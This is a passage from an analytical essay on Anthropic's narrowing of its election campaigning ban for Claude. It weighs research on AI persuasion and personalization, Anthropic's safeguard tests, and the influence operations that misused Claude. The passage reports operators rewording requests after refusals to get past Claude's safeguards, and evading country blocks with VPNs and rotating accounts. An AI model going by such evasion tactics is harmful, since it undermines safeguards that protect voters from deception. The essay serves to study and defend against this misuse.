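Experts on elections and technology paid more attention to Anthropic's politics and safeguards than to the narrowing of the ban. In *Anthropic*, part of a series of forecasts about AI and elections, Harbath (2026) described the company as a contrarian in Washington, willing to oppose the Trump administration. Harbath, who used to work on elections at Facebook, warned that Anthropic could become a bigger target if it kept weighing in on political topics. Harbath drafted the post with Claude and used it to promise paying subscribers a look at an opportunity in campaign technology that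 most political operatives had not yet noticed. This suggests Harbath saw campaign use mainly as an opportunity for practitioners.

When Anthropic advertised that Claude would not carry ads, Harbath was skeptical because companies often make "blanket promises" that they abandon when the market or the technology changes. The remark also fits the history of the campaigning ban quite well. Anthropic never promised to keep the ban forever, but it replaced a blanket rule as its product and customers changed.

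In a June 2026 article for Tech Policy Press, Bernard compared the companies' plans for the midterms and did not criticize Anthropic for narrowing its rules. Bernard wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI prohibited a similar range of election-related uses, and cautioned that written policies do little to stop a determined bad actor. The article also described a letter that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sent to technology companies in March. Warner's letter recommended measures against deceptive election content, an aim much closer to that of Anthropic's 2025 rules than to a ban on all campaigning.

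In October 2026, most headlines about Anthropic's new policy focused on an added rule against "sustained and needless" cruelty toward its models, rather than on the election rules. Prada's *Anthropic Is Banning ‘Cruel’ Treatment of Claude. Yes, the Chatbot* (2026) and Kimmins's *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (2026) are typical. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reported a backlash against the cruelty rule.

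Reports that did mention elections disagreed about which way the policy had moved. Shanklin wrote in Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) that the company was "tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms". Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) described additional safeguards against election interference. A Ukrainian report, Сизов's *Anthropic змінює політику використання, щоб заборонити втручання у вибори* (2026), said in its headline that Anthropic was changing the policy to ban election interference, which it had already banned for years. But Rijo, who writes for people in online advertising, reported that campaigns no longer faced a blanket ban on personalized targeting.

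Both descriptions have some basis in the text. Anthropic added detail to its rules on deception and lowered its threshold for enforcement, but it also deleted the targeting clause. Rijo compared the old and new versions, whereas a journalist who read only the new one would have seen a long list of prohibitions and no sign that one had been removed. Anthropic may have added to the confusion by saying near the top of its announcement that most of the updates clarified existing rules.

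For honest campaigns, "easing" is the better description. The rules against deception became more specific, but Anthropic acknowledged that it had already prohibited the networks of fake accounts and news sites that its new section describes. The phrase "ahead of the midterms" was also misleading, because the new rules took effect after the vote.

Campaign professionals and civil society groups seem to have published almost nothing about the removal of the targeting clause. The closest thing to a public objection is the June 2026 letter, written before the change, in which 24 organizations asked AI developers to restrict targeted campaigning. The silence may not mean much, because Anthropic announced the change less than four weeks before a national election, when these groups were busy, and consultants who planned to use the new freedom had little reason to draw attention to it.

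## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

The disagreement over Anthropic's rules is partly about values, and no experiment can settle whether it is fair to send every voter a different letter. The two sides also disagree about facts, such as how much more persuasive AI is when it has voter data, whether anyone can reliably tell honest campaigns from deceptive ones, and how much difference one company's rules can make.

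### Does tailoring make AI more persuasive?

If messages tailored to a voter's profile change far more minds than generic ones, Anthropic gave up an important safeguard when it removed the targeting clause. If tailoring adds little, the clause mostly hindered nonprofits, election officials and ordinary campaigns.

Worries about tailored political messages predate Claude. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), a review of research, describes how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, scraped data from 50 million Facebook users to target ads in 2016. It also notes that tailoring messages to what voters care about may increase participation.

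Two studies from 2024 reached different results on whether targeting makes political messages more persuasive. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found that political ads matched to a person's personality worked better than ads that were not (*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*). In a study of about 8,600 people, Hackenburg and Margetts had OpenAI's GPT-4 write messages on the spot, some of them using the reader's personal data (*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*). The messages were persuasive, but the targeted ones were not measurably more so than the others.

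In a much larger later test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers then compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

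In some conversations the model also received the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it. In others, the researchers had trained the model on personal data that included age, gender and party, or used such data to pick the most promising replies. Across these methods, personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, roughly 20 times as much. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points.

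However, these experiments cover only part of what campaigns do with voter data. The researchers chose the issue for each participant, while a campaign also uses data to decide whom to contact and what to talk about. A campaign that can afford 10,000 calls gains a lot by skipping people who never vote, even if it reads everyone the same script. The models without personal data could also adapt to what people told them during the chat, which a letter cannot do. Personal data might therefore matter more in letters, although the study by Hackenburg and Margetts used written messages and found no clear advantage from using it.

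In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that advocated for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. The conversations had only three to five rounds. In the US experiment, which had about 2,300 participants, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved potential Trump voters about four times as much as a typical ad does, according to Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around ten points. Personalization again added very little.

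These results weaken the case for the targeting clause, at least as a defense against unusually powerful messages. But they strengthen the case against campaign chatbots, which can persuade quite well without knowing anything about the voter in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, with GPT-4.5, a conversation was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Anthropic's 2024 text prohibited chatbots that argue for a candidate. Its 2025 text seems to have allowed them if they were honest, disclosed that they were AI and used no individual data, and the current text seems to do the same. OpenAI's rule against public campaign chatbots fits this evidence better than the targeting clause did.

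It is much less clear how many votes any of this would change. Nature Asia (2025) pointed out that participants in the study by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might not carry over to real politics. In the British experiments, conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants had signed up for a paid survey. A voter who gets a campaign text may spend only a few seconds on it. The effects also fade. About a third remained after more than a month in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, and 36% to 42% remained after one month in the British ones.

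Voters may also resent attempts to persuade them with AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine that a campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them to change their mind about an issue. It reports that people reacted negatively to the use of AI and, separately, to the attempt to persuade them. They may react differently to a real chatbot that turns out to be polite and well informed.

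*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants talked to a chatbot based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others watched a campaign ad of 30 to 60 seconds. The persuasive effects of the two differed by only 0.001 percentage points. This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that chatbots persuade more than ads, but the ads in this experiment may have been better than most. Lin and colleagues compared their results with the usual effects of video ads, while this experiment tested particular ads directly.

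Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also long out of date. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary online workers, top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The paper also mentions reports that campaigns now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, so the laboratory setting is becoming less artificial.

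### Can anyone tell honest campaigning from deception?

Narrow rules are useful only if Claude and Anthropic's staff can recognize deception. If they often miss it, or often refuse honest campaigns by mistake, a broad ban becomes more attractive because it is simpler.

Anthropic's April 2026 tests suggest that Claude handles clear cases very well. On 300 harmful and 300 legitimate prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8%, which is about one mistake in 600. Anthropic based the prompts on how people talk to Claude about elections, but it sorted them as harmful or legitimate beforehand. The hard cases are requests that could be either, depending on who is asking and what they will do with the answer.

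In a second test, closer to this problem, Anthropic simulated longer conversations in which a user works toward an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Those are good scores for a model working alone, but a user who is refused can start a new conversation and try again. Anthropic therefore also relies on monitoring after release and on investigators who can look at an account's whole history.

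Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence operation on their own. With safeguards and training in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more capable model, completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. This was the first time Anthropic had run the test, and the two models' results are a reason to keep watching capabilities closely.

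In an October 2026 post, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 scored 99% on political even-handedness, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). In April, Opus 4.7 had scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 96%. The Stochastic Parrot, a site run largely by AI, also tried 36 pairs of mirror-image political prompts on two of the newer models. Judges from outside Anthropic rated their answers even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. Even-handedness matters once campaigns are allowed to use Claude, because a model that wrote better speeches for one party would favor that party. But these scores don't measure whether Claude can spot a fake grassroots movement.

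Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described nine influence operations in which governments, state media, private firms and political activists had used Claude. Anthropic's rules had prohibited this kind of deception all along.

One operation, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake news sites. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and changed its political slant to suit whoever appeared to be paying. Another operation, linked to a technology company in Istanbul, sold an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. It used census data and millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and it managed about a thousand fake accounts.

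Many of the operators were open with Claude about what they were doing. In Kenya, someone asked for batches of exactly 50 political tweets and told Claude to make them look like spontaneous comments from the public. Someone in Bangladesh generated false stories for livestreams with a program they named "fake_news_3.py". Cases like these suggest that deception is often visible in a conversation. But Anthropic can only report operations that it noticed, and it is more likely to notice careless ones. A user who asks for 50 upbeat tweets without explaining why looks much like an ordinary campaign volunteer.

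Operators also changed their wording when Claude refused. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified one document as material for political defamation, and the operator negotiated milder language and carried on. A broad ban makes this harder, since the milder version is still political. A ban on targeting may also help, because it gives Claude a reason to refuse requests for voter-profiling tools before anyone mentions fake accounts.

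The broad ban did not keep such people out, and a rule against campaigning is unlikely to deter people who are willing to invent journalists. The French network registered its sites in mid-2025. On 11 September 2025, four days before the ban ended, the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anthropic had already described a commercial influence network in its first threat report in March 2025, months before the ban ended.

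Most of the nine operations reached few real people. Anthropic rated reach on a six-level scale, and most of the operations it rated were at the third level or below. The main exception was a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, which broadcast its material daily on an FM radio station. Reach was low partly because Anthropic stopped some operations before they had built an audience, but influence operations also often fail without any enforcement.

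An honest campaign can mislead people by accident, and the evidence on this risk is more favorable to a ban. In the most persuasive setups tested by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made an average of 22.1 factual claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Nature Asia reported that Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, reviewing the work of Lin and colleagues, warned that AI models can spread inaccuracies "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

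A well-meaning campaign that uses a chatbot to answer voters could easily break Anthropic's rules against false political information. It can't check the chatbot's answers before thousands of voters read them, as it could with a leaflet.

### How much does one company's rule change?

A ban by one company matters most if many campaigns want its model and have no good substitute. In that case, the ban may prevent a lot of harm, but it also holds back honest campaigns a lot. If few campaigns use Claude, or they can easily switch to something else, a ban does little good or harm, so evidence of low use doesn't clearly help either side.

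For its October 2026 post, Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week. In the United States, about 5.75% of conversations in the Claude app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. People asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of conversations. About 0.002% broke the election rules.

The 0.002% rate amounts to five conversations in the whole sample, out of about 1,275 on elections. A few more or fewer would change the rate a lot. The targeting clause was still in force that week, so some of the five may have been honest attempts to tailor a message.

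The bigger limitation is that these shares cover only Claude.ai, the consumer app. A company that builds campaign software would normally connect it to Claude through the developer interface, which lets a program send requests automatically. The Bangladeshi operator used this interface to produce fake stories in fixed batches, and the Malaysian platform was built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A sample of app conversations would miss both. The number of conversations is also a poor measure of harm, since one long session can produce a tool that manages a thousand accounts.

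Political use of Claude rose sharply as the midterms approached. Anthropic found that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations in the app touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the October share. More people used Claude during these midterms than during any earlier US election.

Most of them wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which used Anthropic's published data, also found that people get information from Claude rather than recommendations. But in judicial races and ballot measures, where voters often know very little, people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide. Claude may therefore influence elections more through its answers to voters than through anything campaigns write with it, and rules on campaigning do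 not affect those answers.

Anthropic's rules also have little effect on fake videos of candidates, perhaps the best-known worry about AI in elections. Anthropic does not offer models that generate images, video or audio, as Bernard noted in June. A campaign can use Claude to script and plan a video ad, but it needs another company's model to generate footage.

Viewers may not learn that such footage is artificial. Bernard reported that OpenAI and Google add signals to the media their models generate so that software can recognize it, but that OpenAI acknowledges a determined user can remove them. Anthropic's current policy relies heavily on disclosure, and some campaigns may not disclose AI use unless forced to.

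A campaign that wants to avoid company rules can use a model with downloadable weights. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, and added a second model that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of this size can run on a laptop, where no company can see how people use them, so even an agreement among all the large AI companies would not stop a campaign with a competent engineer.

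Still, the substitutes for Claude are imperfect. The Iranian operators in the September report used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, which Anthropic blocks in their country, and the one in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. They probably wouldn't have gone to that trouble if a free model had worked as well for them. A school board candidate without an engineer is even less likely to set up a model at home, so a ban at Anthropic can hinder both honest and dishonest users.

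The Kenyan case suggests how companies can limit switching by dishonest users. Anthropic began its investigation after OpenAI sent it a tip about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. The two companies have quite different rules on honest campaigning, but both prohibit networks of fake supporters, and that was enough for them to work together.
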